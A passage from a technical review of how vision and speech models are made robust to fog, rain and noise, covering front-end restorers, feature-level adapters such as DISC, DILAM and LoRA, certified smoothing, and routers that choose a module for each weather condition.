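Kumar and Chadha also found a problem that a switch would not solve. When they moved their networks from Foggy Cityscapes to RTTS, a set of real hazy photographs, both haze removers made detection worse. The larger detector scored 0.666 on its own, 0.616 with AOD-Net and 0.530 with AOD-NetX, which had helped the most on Foggy Cityscapes.

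### Adding what the camera lost

In very dense fog, the camera image may no longer contain a pedestrian's outline, so a restorer that has only that image must invent a plausible one. In *SenseWeather*, Ke, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other sensors could measure what the colour camera misses. They recorded simulated docks and industrial sites in severe rain, snow, dust, fog and darkness with a colour camera, a depth sensor and an infrared camera. Their front ends combine these inputs into an ordinary colour image, which frozen models then process.

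One of those models was Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a written description. It scored 30.9% mAP50 on the degraded images and 42.1% on clear ones. Three of the four restorers that used only the colour image lowered the score, the worst of them to 11.5%. The fourth, an adapted version of the Qwen image editor, raised it to 35.7%. With depth and infrared added, the same editor raised it to 41.1%, closing about nine-tenths of the gap between the degraded and clear scores.

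The extra sensors improved all ten pairings of a restorer and a detector. They added 7.1 points in fog and 6.4 in dust, averaged over detection and question answering, but almost nothing in rain or snow, where the simulated weather damaged the image less. They also lowered the Qwen restorer's PSNR, measured on a separate test set, from 14.27 to 13.40 decibels, so image quality again did not predict usefulness.

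Even the best restorer using only the colour image did not help with every task. When it cleaned the input to a small model that answers questions about images, the model's accuracy at identifying a marked object rose from 56.5% to 66.1%, but its accuracy on whether an object was present fell from 73.8% to 67.1%. The degraded images had not harmed this second task, since the model scored 73.5% on clear ones. All of these scenes come from a simulator, and real depth and infrared sensors can also degrade in fog.

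### Denoising before speech recognition

Speech engineers have long put noise reduction in front of a recogniser, but two recent studies suggest that this can now make recognition less accurate overall. Both use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, recorded 500 mock medical consultations and added hospital sounds, short bursts of noise or random hiss, each at three levels. They tested four speech recognisers, including Whisper and Gemini, on each recording with and without denoising by MetricGAN+, a network that estimates how much of each frequency to keep at each moment. MetricGAN+ was trained to maximise scores that predict how good speech sounds to people. Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and recording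 condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. In loud background noise, for example, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%.

*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (Islam, Nahar and Hamid, 2026) tested SAM-Audio, a newer and much more general system that isolates a sound the user describes in words. On 824 noisy English recordings, SAM-Audio brought the signal closer to the clean original, raising PSNR from 32.3 to 36.0 decibels. Yet the error rate rose for all five sizes of Whisper, both on these recordings and on 929 Bengali clips from YouTube.

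Some of these results mean little, because several Whisper models already had error rates above 100% on the raw audio and were hardly transcribing. In the more credible cases, cleaning also raised the error rate, from 10.5% to 21.7% for Whisper's "base" model on English and from 65.8% to 77.4% for the largest model on Bengali.

Each study tested only one denoiser, which had not been trained for recognition, so neither shows that noise reduction always hurts. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which denoising cut the error rate on a standard noisy test by more than 30% in relative terms.

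### Artefacts and built-in robustness

Researchers in both fields offer two explanations for these losses. First, restoration leaves *artefacts*, such as halos around objects, smeared frequencies or invented texture. People may not notice them, but they differ from anything in the base model's training data. Second, the base model already works well in the condition, so cleaning can improve little. Whisper, for instance, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, much of it noisy.

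One formula can combine the two explanations. Suppose that fog lowers a model's accuracy by *L* points, that the front end recovers a share *s* of that loss, and that its artefacts lower accuracy by *a* points. The net gain is *s*·*L* − *a*, which shrinks if the model's built-in robustness keeps *L* small or if the artefacts are harmful enough to make *a* large.

Some of the experiments separate the two terms. Chondhekar and colleagues also denoised their original recordings, to which they had added no noise. The denoiser had little to fix, so L was close to zero, but error rates still rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. Built-in robustness alone would have left error rates unchanged, so artefacts or lost detail must account for the rise. The drone study varied L instead. In dense fog, the tracking score fell by 0.59 for detectors trained on clear images, but by only 0.32 for those whose training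 images were half foggy and half clear. Cleaning raised the score by 0.24 for the first group and lowered it by 0.05 for the second.

The formula is simplified, because artefacts probably get worse as the restorer has more to repair. Denoising harmed the recognisers most in heavy random hiss, which was also the most harmful noise for several of them. Training the base model on restored images should also reduce a, because the artefacts are then in its training data. In the HazyDet tests, such training narrowed the gap between the best and worst front ends from 17.7 points to 5.8. But the base model then depends on its front end, as in Menik and Ramaswamy's cloud experiment.

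How much a haze remover helps therefore depends on how the detector behind it was trained. If a team replaces its base model with one trained on more varied weather, the same haze remover may start to make detection worse.

### A front end with a proof

For one kind of disturbance, small changes to the pixels, a front end on a frozen classifier comes with a mathematical guarantee, even if an attacker has chosen the changes to cause a mistake. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the input, removes it with a trained denoiser, and passes the result to the classifier. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and takes the most frequent answer.

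The guarantee comes from an earlier theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most frequent class has a probability of at least p₁ and every other class has at most p₂, no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

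The theorem holds for any classifier, including the denoiser and frozen classifier combined. A poor denoiser makes the predictions less consistent, which lowers p₁ and shrinks R, but the proof still holds. Salman and colleagues could also train the denoiser so that the classifier's predictions on denoised images matched its predictions on the originals, which is a form of training for the task.

On ImageNet, their method correctly classified 33% of images with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% by training the classifier itself on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) later reached 71% with a ready-made image generator as the denoiser and a stronger ready-made classifier, without retraining either.

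The main drawback is that the system needs many passes per image, because it has to estimate p₁ by sampling. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies this bound is 0.933, which limits R to 1.5σ. For 10,000 copies the limit on R rises to 3.2σ, but a camera that records 30 images per second would then need 300,000 passes through the denoiser and the classifier every second.

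Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single step. Compared with methods that use an image generator as the denoiser, this cut computation on ImageNet by a factor of about 85 and raised guaranteed accuracy by 5.3% on average. However, the method is not modular, because the new network replaces the frozen classifier.

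The guarantee does not extend to fog, because fog changes the image far too much. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colours each), here scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.5 allows these values to change by about 0.0013 on average, a third of one brightness level out of 255. Fog that shifts every value by 0.2 is a change of size 78, more than 150 times the radius. To cover that change with 10,000 copies, σ would have to be about 24, and noise that strong would completely obscure the image.

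## How can a module work inside the network?

A module inside the network corrects the features that each layer passes to the next, instead of cleaning the image. The smallest such modules replace two numbers per filter. At the other extreme, replacing every weight creates a second network.

### What fog does to a layer

A layer's output consists of *channels*. Each channel holds the response of one learned filter at every position in the image. Many vision networks then apply *batch normalisation*, which puts each channel on a standard scale:

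output = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is the filter's response, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that channel over the training images. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The scale γ and the shift β are ordinary weights learned in training. Everything except x stays fixed once training ends, so a detector trained on clear days normalizes its responses to every later image with the clear-day mean and variance.

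Suppose one filter responds to vertical outlines, with a clear-day mean of 10 and a variance of 25, and that γ = 1 and β = 0. A pedestrian's outline produces a response of 20, which becomes (20 − 10)/5 = 2, well above average. Fog then reduces every response to 40% of its clear-day value. The channel's mean falls to 4 and its variance to 4, and the pedestrian's response falls to 8. The network still uses the clear-day statistics, so it computes (8 − 10)/5 = −0.4. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which removes the response to the outline. With the statistics of foggy images, the result is (8 − 4)/2 = 2, the same as on a clear day.

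Real fog dims distant objects more than near ones. A single mean and variance per channel can correct only the average dimming, so distant objects remain too faint.

### One set of statistics per condition

The simplest remedy is to measure the statistics again in the new weather. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, in *The Norm Must Go On*, did this with a method called DUA, which updates the statistics image by image:

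new μ = (1 − m) · old μ + m · (mean of the current image)

The variance follows the same rule. The step size m starts at about 0.1 and shrinks with each image, so the values settle. DUA needs no labels and calculates no error signal.

The team tested it with YOLOv3, an older detector, on KITTI road images with software-generated fog (30 m visibility) or rain (200 mm per hour). Averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, DUA raised mAP50 in fog from 27.1 to 44.3, while full training with labels reached 66.3. In rain, DUA raised it from 67.3 to 74.4, and full training reached 82.2. In both conditions, new statistics produced a little under half the improvement of full training with labels.

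DUA keeps only the latest statistics, so the detector does worse for a while when the weather changes back. It scored 90.7 on clear images at first and 84.9 when clear images returned after fog, then recovered to 89.3 as it adapted again. DUA therefore fails the requirement that a robustness module leave clear-day behaviour unchanged.

*An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (Mirza, Masana and colleagues, 2022) presents DISC, a method built on DUA that stores one set of means and variances per weather condition. When the weather changes, the system loads the matching set into an otherwise frozen detector. Loading the clear-day set restores the original detector exactly. DISC needs a small number of unlabelled images from each condition and a signal indicating which condition applies.

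The DISC experiments also used YOLOv3 and KITTI with simulated fog, rain and snow. The paper lists running averages over the conditions met so far, but the score for each condition can be worked out by subtraction because neither DISC nor the untouched detector changes its score on earlier conditions. DISC raised mAP50 from about 26 to 41 in fog, from 68 to 74 in rain and from 22 to 32 in snow.

Fine-tuning trains all the weights further on labelled images of each condition in turn. When trained until it stopped improving, the fine-tuned detector averaged 76.2 over the four conditions, against 59.7 for DISC and 51.8 for the untouched detector. With only one pass through the images of each condition, it averaged 39.6, worse than both DISC and the untouched detector. DISC is therefore a partial repair for a team that lacks labelled bad-weather images or the time to train on them.

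### Learning the scale and shift

DILAM, from Leitner, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *Sit Back and Relax*, stores γ and β for each condition instead of μ and σ². These make up less than 2% of a typical detector's parameters. Training needs unlabelled foggy images and a record of the features' statistics on clear days. At each normalisation layer except the first few, it reduces

|μ(foggy) − μ(clear)| + |σ²(foggy) − σ²(clear)|

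The comparison runs position by position across the image. The error signal passes back through the whole network, but only γ and β change.

A new scale and shift can do everything that new statistics can. Apart from the tiny ε, replacing μ and σ with fog values has the same effect as keeping the old ones and setting γ′ = γσ/σ_fog and β′ = β + γ(μ − μ_fog)/σ_fog. In the example above, γ′ = 2.5 and β′ = 3, so the pedestrian's −0.4 becomes 2.5 × (−0.4) + 3 = 2. DILAM's advantage must therefore come from how it chooses the numbers. DISC uses measured averages, whereas DILAM adjusts all the layers together until the features resemble those of a clear day.

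| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched detector | 90.1 | 64.5 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| DISC | 90.1 | 68.1 | 27.8 | 24.8 | 52.7 |
| DILAM | 90.1 | 80.3 | 44.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 |

*mAP50 on KITTI with simulated weather. The rain, fog and snow scores are calculated from running averages in Leitner and colleagues and may be off by up to 0.4 points.*

Fine-tuning with labels, again limited to one pass per condition, averaged 63.3 at the end but showed severe forgetting along the way. Its average was 86.5 over clear and rainy images after training on rain, then 30.6 over clear, rainy and foggy images after training on fog. The comparison does not include fine-tuning until performance stops improving, which did much better in the DISC experiments.

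Leitner and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost by adjusting only γ and β. They trained on labelled images from all four conditions together, and the average was 73.9 when only γ and β could change and 80.0 when all the weights could. A channel-by-channel correction can thus be quite effective, at least in simulated weather, the only kind either study tested.

DILAM also works with more networks than DISC. Many recent vision models use transformers, which usually have layer normalisation. This computes the mean and variance afresh for each input, so DISC has no stored statistics to swap, but the layers still have the scale and shift that DILAM uses.

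A set of numbers for "fog" must also cover fogs of very different density. For example, *CD-Buffer* (2026), a newer method that adapts a detector while it runs, reports a detection score on KITTI of 44.8 at 50 m visibility and 68.4 at 150 m.

### Corrections that vary across the image

Normalisation treats every position in a channel alike. A small addition removes that limit. LDB, from Song, He and colleagues, in *Non-exemplar Domain Incremental Object Detection via Learning Domain Bias* (2024), adds a learned vector v to the features in each block of a frozen transformer:

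new features = old features + g · v

The vector is the same everywhere in the image, but a small linear layer calculates its strength g at each position from the features there. This lets a distant, hazy patch receive a larger correction than the road just ahead. Each condition has its own vectors, linear layers and output layers, and training them requires labelled images.

The LDB team trained a detector on BDD100K, then added one module for Cityscapes and another for a version of Cityscapes with artificial rain. The modules added 0.13% more parameters. LDB scored 50.2 mAP50 on the rainy images and averaged 51.1 across all three datasets, compared with 43.6 for fine-tuning on one dataset after another and 58.5 for joint training on all of them.

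In a smaller test, Song and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers and then tested it on handwritten digits, where its accuracy was 39%. Retraining only the network's biases, the constants that its layers add, raised accuracy to 87%. Evidently the frozen weights still grouped the digits sensibly, and a shift was enough to separate the groups. But classifying digits is a far easier task than interpreting street scenes.

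### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

None of these modules can use one channel to correct another. Suppose one channel responds to uniform grey, and its signal leaks into the channel for outlines. Subtracting a fraction of the first channel from the second would correct this, but that requires a matrix.

A *bottleneck adapter* is a small two-layer network inserted after an existing layer. It changes the features h to

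h + U · f(D · h)

The matrix D compresses the features to a few numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result to the original size. If the features have 1,000 numbers and D compresses them to 8, D and U have 8,000 entries each. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) uses such an adapter, with fewer than a million parameters, to label pixels in bad-weather images, and needs no separate network to restore the images.

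LoRA changes an existing weight matrix W instead:

output = (W + BA) · x

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has 1,000,000 entries. At *rank* 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so the module has 16,000 parameters, 1.6% as many as W. The matrix A computes eight numbers from the features, and B turns them into changes to all 1,000 outputs. Engineers usually start B at zero, so the network behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

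Because BA has the same shape as W, engineers can add it to W before the system runs, so the adapter adds no computation. Merging several LoRA adapters is harder. A bottleneck adapter has a nonlinear step, so it must remain a separate calculation, but that step lets it act strongly on some features and not at all on others.

The low rank limits LoRA, since an adapter of rank 8 can make only eight independent corrections. But raising the rank does not always help. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) adapts an image-generating model to a range of vision tasks, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. After 50,000 training steps on Cityscapes, an adapter of rank 64 scored 53.5 mIoU and one of rank 256 scored 52.4. The best adapter stayed 5 points behind full training on Cityscapes, although it did better on estimating depth and surface orientation. These tests covered new tasks rather than new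 weather, and a fog adapter has less to change in a model that already labels pixels well.

### One adapter per condition

In *RobuMTL*, Shaffee and Reda (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of six conditions: clean images, rain, snow, fog, noise and blur. The adapters sit in the encoder of a small transformer called Swin-Tiny. The encoder computes features, and its original weights stay frozen. The network performs four tasks at once, including labelling pixels and estimating surface orientation. The weather effects were added by software to PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs.

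| System | Training images | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | Clean only | 52.6 |
| One LoRA adapter for everything | All conditions | 57.5 |
| All weights trained | All conditions | 58.6 |
| A separate network for each task | All conditions | 61.6 |
| One LoRA adapter per condition | All conditions | 63.1 |
| One LoRA adapter, output network and set of normalisation layers per condition | All conditions | 63.9 |

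*Pixel-labelling scores over clean and degraded images, from Shaffee and Reda.*

Giving each condition its own adapter instead of sharing one raised the score by 5.6 points. But the version that scored 63.1 is not fully modular. After training the adapters, Shaffee and Reda further trained the shared output networks and normalisation layers on all six conditions, so adding a seventh adapter would probably mean repeating that step. The version in the last row avoids this by storing more for each condition. They give the total size as 30.9 million parameters, against 29.5 million for the plain network, but this figure does not rise when they add the other five adapters. It therefore seems to count only the parameters in use at one time, and the stored system must be larger.

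LoRA can also adapt a front end, such as a haze remover trained on artificial fog, to real haze, where there is no haze-free version of each photo to train towards. *Bilevel Layer-Positioning LoRA for Real Image Dehazing* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses text in place of the missing haze-free photo. It relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences as vectors in a common space. Let v be the change in CLIP's vector from the hazy input to the cleaned output, and w the change from "a photo with haze" to "a clear photo". Training reduces the error 1 − cos(v, w), which is smallest when v and w point in the same direction. With a prompt about nighttime haze, the same method adapts a haze remover to night.

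The adapters took 0.94 hours to train, compared with 4.2 hours for training all the weights, and added 3% to the network's size. Image quality was nearly the same on one automatic score, at 64.40 with the adapters and 64.43 with full training. Such scores measure appearance, which does not predict detection performance well.

Some systems don't use a fixed list of adapters. In *Continual Adaptation* (2025), a network generates the adapter's parameters from the current environment, much as θ(c) in Yao and colleagues' scheme depends on the context. The full system averaged 30.7% on a dataset of driving scenes in varied weather, compared with 28.9% for a variant with plain LoRA. *ER-LoRA* (2025) instead trains a single adapter on daytime images alone, on the premise that a large frozen vision model already contains enough knowledge to estimate depth at night or in rain. This removes the need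 for bad-weather data, but it also means that the part for one condition can't be replaced separately.

### Learned prompts

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. A *learned prompt* is an extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The attention layers process the combined list [p; h], where p is the prompts and h is the image tokens, and training changes only p. If each token has 1,000 numbers, 50 prompts have 50,000 parameters. *Shallow* prompts enter only at the first layer, while *deep* prompts enter at every layer.

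*Incremental Object Detection with Prompt-based Methods*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues, tested whether prompts let a detector learn one domain after another. The main test covered five domains: daytime streets, thermal images, a fisheye camera, a gated camera (which times its exposure to pulses of light) and an event camera (which records changes in brightness). A large transformer stayed frozen except for its output layer. The three prompt methods, L2P, DualPrompt and S-Prompt, came from image classification.

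| System | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| Output layer trained on each domain in turn, no prompts | 16.2 |
| Nothing trained after the first domain | 23.5 |
| S-Prompt | 22.8 |
| L2P | 23.3 |
| DualPrompt | 23.8 |
| Deep prompts, with 1% of old images mixed into training | 26.9 |
| Separate deep prompts and output layer for each domain | 33.1 |

*From Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues. The rows for the three prompt methods and for mixed-in images show the versions with the output layer frozen after the first domain.*

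The best of the three ready-made methods beat a detector that had no training after the first domain by 0.3 points. This small gain is not evidence against prompts in general, because the method in the last row beat separate output layers without prompts, which averaged 26.9, by more than 6 points. That method comes closest to a robustness module, since each domain has its own parts and the system is told which to use. The three ready-made methods use shallower prompts and have to select them from the image.

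Weather plays little part in that average, but Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues also trained prompts separately on night scenes and on a mixture of fog, snow and rain. Without prompts, a newly trained output layer scored 20.5 at night and 48.5 in bad weather. The best shallow prompts raised these scores to 21.8 and 48.7, and the best deep prompts raised them to 23.4 and 51.1. For the event camera, whose images look least like ordinary photographs, deep prompts more than doubled the score, from 12.2 to 25.4.

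The LDB experiments support the same conclusion. On rainy Cityscapes, L2P and S-Prompt scored 44.8 and 44.7, more than 5 points below LDB, although LDB used fewer extra parameters. Song and colleagues argue that prompts at the input cannot reshape the features of a frozen network enough. LDB corrects every block directly, and deep prompts also act in every layer.

### A whole model per condition

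The largest change a module can make is to replace every weight. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving Under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker train a complete pixel-labelling network, called a condition expert, on each condition alone. They use small additional networks to choose between the experts.

A system with one expert for Cityscapes and one for all of ACDC's bad weather scored 61.5 mIoU on Cityscapes and 59.5 on ACDC. A single network that learned Cityscapes and then ACDC fell to 41.6 on Cityscapes but reached 61.8 on ACDC, 2.3 points above the expert. Its earlier training on clear streets probably helped it in bad weather. The ACDC expert didn't have that training, since after general pretraining it learned only from ACDC's 1,600 street images. A small module on a frozen base model avoids this disadvantage because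 it uses what the base model has already learned.

Forgetting was more severe on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. A network trained on day, night, fog, rain and overcast scenes, in that order, ended with 29.5 mIoU on night scenes, compared with 77.8 for a night expert.

### Why the layer matters

The batch normalisation example gives one reason to correct features early. Once a layer has turned the pedestrian's −0.4 into zero, no later scaling can recover it. An early correction also gives every later layer input similar to what it was trained on. But early layers carry raw noise, and a powerful module there can learn the details of particular snowflakes or raindrops.

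The experiments suggest that a module should adjust several layers. Mirza and colleagues updated the statistics of different parts of a small image classifier, which misclassified 49.2% of corrupted photographs before any update. Updating only the first of its three blocks reduced the error to 36.8%, only the second to 35.3% and only the third to 32.8%. Updating all the layers reduced it to 26.8%.

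Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved a detector from photographs to clip art, watercolours and comics. The average score was 51.4 with modules in the last three of the transformer's twelve blocks, 55.2 with six blocks, 56.6 with nine and 56.8 with all twelve. But on the original photographs, the score fell from 84.7 to 82.4 as they added modules. The base model had not changed, so the drop probably came from the system misclassifying some photographs as drawings and applying the wrong module, which does more damage when it alters more blocks.

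Shaffee and Reda vary the rank instead of leaving layers out. Their adapters have rank 16 in the first stage of the network, then 32, 64 and 128 in the next three. When the early ranks were too high, snow, noise and blur did more harm to pixel labelling and estimates of surface orientation. Halving all four ranks gave the best results on degraded images but lowered accuracy on clean ones.

The best layers to adapt vary from one network to another. Zhang and colleagues fully adapted two haze-removal networks to real haze, then copied the changed parts into the original networks to see which changes mattered. In both, the last block of the encoder produced most of the improvement, but the important layers within that block differed. Their method therefore gives each LoRA adapter a gate α between 0 and 1, so that the layer's weights become W + α·s·BA, where s is a fixed scale. It trains the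 gates along with the adapters, selects the layers with the highest gates and continues training only those.

Where a module is useful may also depend on what has gone wrong. *Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) found that the box-placing part of a frozen detector still worked well on drone views, underwater animals and marine litter. Its system therefore uses prompts to adapt only the decoder. Fog is a different problem because it can hide an object so well that the detector never proposes a box for it.

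### Reach and dependence

A module that can change the network's computation in more ways can correct more, but usually needs more data. DISC only rescales and shifts each channel, and a few unlabelled images are enough to measure the values it uses. LoRA can also mix channels, but most of the adapters described here were trained on labelled images of each condition.

Deeper changes can also do more harm in the wrong weather. Mirza and colleagues tested each condition's module on all the other conditions. DISC's rain and snow statistics never did noticeably worse than its clear-day statistics in any condition. Its fog statistics lowered accuracy on snow, but a complete detector trained on fog lost far more.

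The most important limitation for modularity is that each module depends on the base model it was made for. DISC's stored means, for example, belong to particular channels. If a team retrains the same architecture from a new random start, the filter that responded to outlines may end up in another channel or disappear, and its stored mean then corrects something unrelated. A LoRA adapter depends on even more of the base model's details, because its matrix A was trained to extract particular combinations of channels and its matrix B to add changes that suit the layers that follow.

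The method can be applied to another base model, but the trained weights can't be reused. Zhang and colleagues improved all four haze-removal models they tried, though each needed its own adapters and its own choice of layers.

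## How does the system choose the right module?

A fog module helps only if the system applies it in fog and leaves it off on clear days. In clear weather it may do harm, as several haze removers did. The router makes that decision while the vehicle is moving, with nobody to check it.

### Sensors, forecasts and classifiers

The simplest router uses a signal from outside the vision system. Many cars have a rain sensor that controls the wipers, and the same signal could switch on a rain module. A clock or a light sensor could do this for night. These signals don't depend on the camera, so they still work when the image is too poor to interpret. But few cars have a fog sensor, and wipers also run when a lorry throws up spray and it isn't raining. Weather forecasts cover more conditions, but only roughly. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (Maghsoumi, Atia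 and Fallah, 2026) notes that weather services can miss a local fog bank, a brief plume of dust, or snow that stays on the road after the snowfall ends.

The next option is a classifier that assigns one condition label to each camera image. The system then applies the module for that condition at full strength. *PVRF* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks: adding a condition often means retraining the classifier, a wrong label selects the wrong module, and a single label discards information about uncertainty and severity. Retraining is the most serious drawback for modularity, because a team can train a snow module without the fog data but needs images of every condition to retrain the classifier.

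### Blending modules

A router can also apply several modules at once, each with its own weight. Suppose it computes a score sᵢ for each condition, which is positive if the condition seems present and negative if it doesn't. A *softmax* turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

The conditions compete, so a higher weight for rain means a lower one for fog. A *sigmoid* treats each condition separately:

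wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ))

With sigmoid weights, several modules can be close to full strength together, or all of them can be nearly off.

PVRF, a system that removes haze, rain and snow from images, combines the two ideas. It asks a frozen vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, a separate yes-or-no question about each type of weather. Each question includes a short definition, because some types of weather look alike. From the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", L_yes and L_no, the system computes sᵢ = (L_yes − L_no)/3 for each type of weather. It passes each sᵢ through a sigmoid, then divides the results by their sum to get the weights. The factor of 3 makes these weights less extreme. The network that restores the image has an adapter branch for each type of weather, and it multiplies each branch's output by its weight and adds up the results.

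| Scene | Scores | Softmax | Sigmoid | PVRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2, −2, −2 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Rain and fog | 2, 2, −2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Clear | −2, −2, −2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

*Weights for rain, fog and snow, in that order, calculated from invented scores.*

In rain and fog together, the sigmoid applies both modules almost fully, while the other two methods apply each at about half strength. On a clear day, weights that must sum to one still apply the three modules at a combined full strength, although the image needs none of them. A softmax router can avoid this by including "clear" among its options. PVRF has no such option, but it also assesses visibility, contrast and sharpness and uses the results to adjust the network's features, which may limit the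 changes to a good image. Dong and colleagues tested PVRF on degraded images, so their results don't establish whether it does.

On haze, rain and snow, the restoring network alone reached an average PSNR of 29.19 decibels. Adding the weighted adapters raised this to 30.06, and adding the answers about visibility, contrast and sharpness raised it to 30.52. Simply enlarging the network to a similar complexity gave 29.49, so extra size explains only a small part of the gain. On images with both low light and haze, the complete system scored 52.6 on an automatic measure of appearance, compared with 44.5 for the best competitor. The evidence that soft weights beat a single hard choice is weaker, because Dong and colleagues give example images instead of scores. They also didn't test whether a detector works better on the restored images.

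The team trained PVRF's branches together with the restoring network, so the branches are not robustness modules in the strict sense. But PVRF's routing method would suit separate modules, because a new condition needs only a new question. Answering the questions takes 0.10 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is too slow for every frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera. Weather rarely changes within a second, though, so not every frame needs checking.

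### What a wrong choice costs

For a router that picks one option per image, the accuracy of the whole system is

accuracy = Σ_c p(c) · Σ_k R(k | c) · A(k, c)

Here p(c) is the share of images taken in condition c, R(k | c) is how often the router chooses module k in that condition, and A(k, c) is the accuracy with that module. Using no module counts as one of the choices.

In an invented example, 80% of images are clear and 20% are foggy. The base model scores 90 on clear images and 50 on foggy ones. With the fog module on, it scores 75 on clear images and 80 on foggy ones.

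- With no module, the system scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82.
- With the module always on, it scores 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 = 76.
- With a perfect router, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88.
- With a router that is wrong 5% of the time in both conditions, it scores 87.1.

So a module that adds 30 points in fog makes the system worse if it is always on. If the router chooses wrongly with probability e in both conditions, the system scores 88 − 18e, and the module no longer helps once e reaches one third.

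Real routers usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If the router wrongly switches the module on for a share f of clear images and fails to switch it on for a share m of foggy ones, the score is 88 − 12f − 6m. False activations lower the score on clear images by up to 15 points, while misses lower the score on foggy images by up to 30. But there are four times as many clear images, so reducing f helps twice as much as reducing m by the same amount.

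If the router can estimate the probability q that an image is foggy, it should switch the module on when the expected gain, 30q, exceeds the expected loss, 15(1 − q). In this example, that means whenever q is above one third.

The formula is exact only if the score is an average over images, which mAP is not, and the router's mistakes are unrelated to how hard an image is for the detector. A router probably misses thin fog more often than thick fog, and the base model still works fairly well in thin fog, so a typical miss may lower the score by less than 30 points.

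### Recognising weather from street images

Maghsoumi and colleagues tested how well a classifier can recognise weather in places unlike those in its training data. They trained four standard networks to distinguish clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand, using 9,105 images from five public collections, which they describe as mostly unlike the view from a car. Average accuracy over the five classes was 94–95% on images from these collections, but fell to 58–74% on 1,886 street images.

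They then adapted the networks using street images without labels. A second network is trained to detect from the features whether an image is a street view, while the classifier's feature layers are trained to make street images indistinguishable from the others. The second network also receives the predicted weather, so that foggy street scenes come to resemble other foggy scenes in particular. Accuracy on street images rose to 79–85%, which is probably a little optimistic because the team used accuracy on the labelled street images to decide when to stop training.

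After adaptation, the classifiers recognised 96–100% of foggy images but only 50–64% of clear ones, a weakness that matters for routing and isn't visible in the average. Performance on clear images fell by about 14 points for two of the four networks, although Maghsoumi and colleagues describe it as preserved. The table below applies their figures for clear and foggy images to the invented example, on the assumption that every clear image mistaken for bad weather receives a module as harmful as the fog module.

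| Network | Adapted | Average of five classes | Clear recognised | Fog recognised | System score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 68.4 | 43.8 | 90.6 | 80.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 85.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 83.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | No | 74.3 | 78.1 | 94.2 | 85.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 83.7 | 64.2 | 98.3 | 83.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No | 62.4 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 81.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 79.1 | 50.3 | 96.1 | 81.8 |
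| VGG16 | No | 58.3 | 59.2 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 83.0 | 64.3 | 99.7 | 83.7 |

*Recognition rates in per cent, from Maghsoumi and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the invented example, where a system without modules scores 82.*

Four of the eight routers would make the system perform worse than it would with no module. The best router in the example is DenseNet-121 without adaptation. Adaptation raised its average accuracy by more than 9 points but lowered the system's performance, because the router misclassified more clear images as bad weather. A team should therefore choose a router by how well the whole system performs on a realistic mix of weather.

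Part of this problem is easy to fix. Maghsoumi and colleagues gave each type of weather equal weight in training, so their classifiers treat fog as if it were as common as clear weather. If fog is four times rarer, as in the example, such a classifier should switch on the fog module only when its estimate of fog, relative to clear weather, exceeds two thirds. Averaging over several seconds of video would also remove random mistakes, but not consistent ones, such as classifying the same pale concrete street as foggy in every frame.

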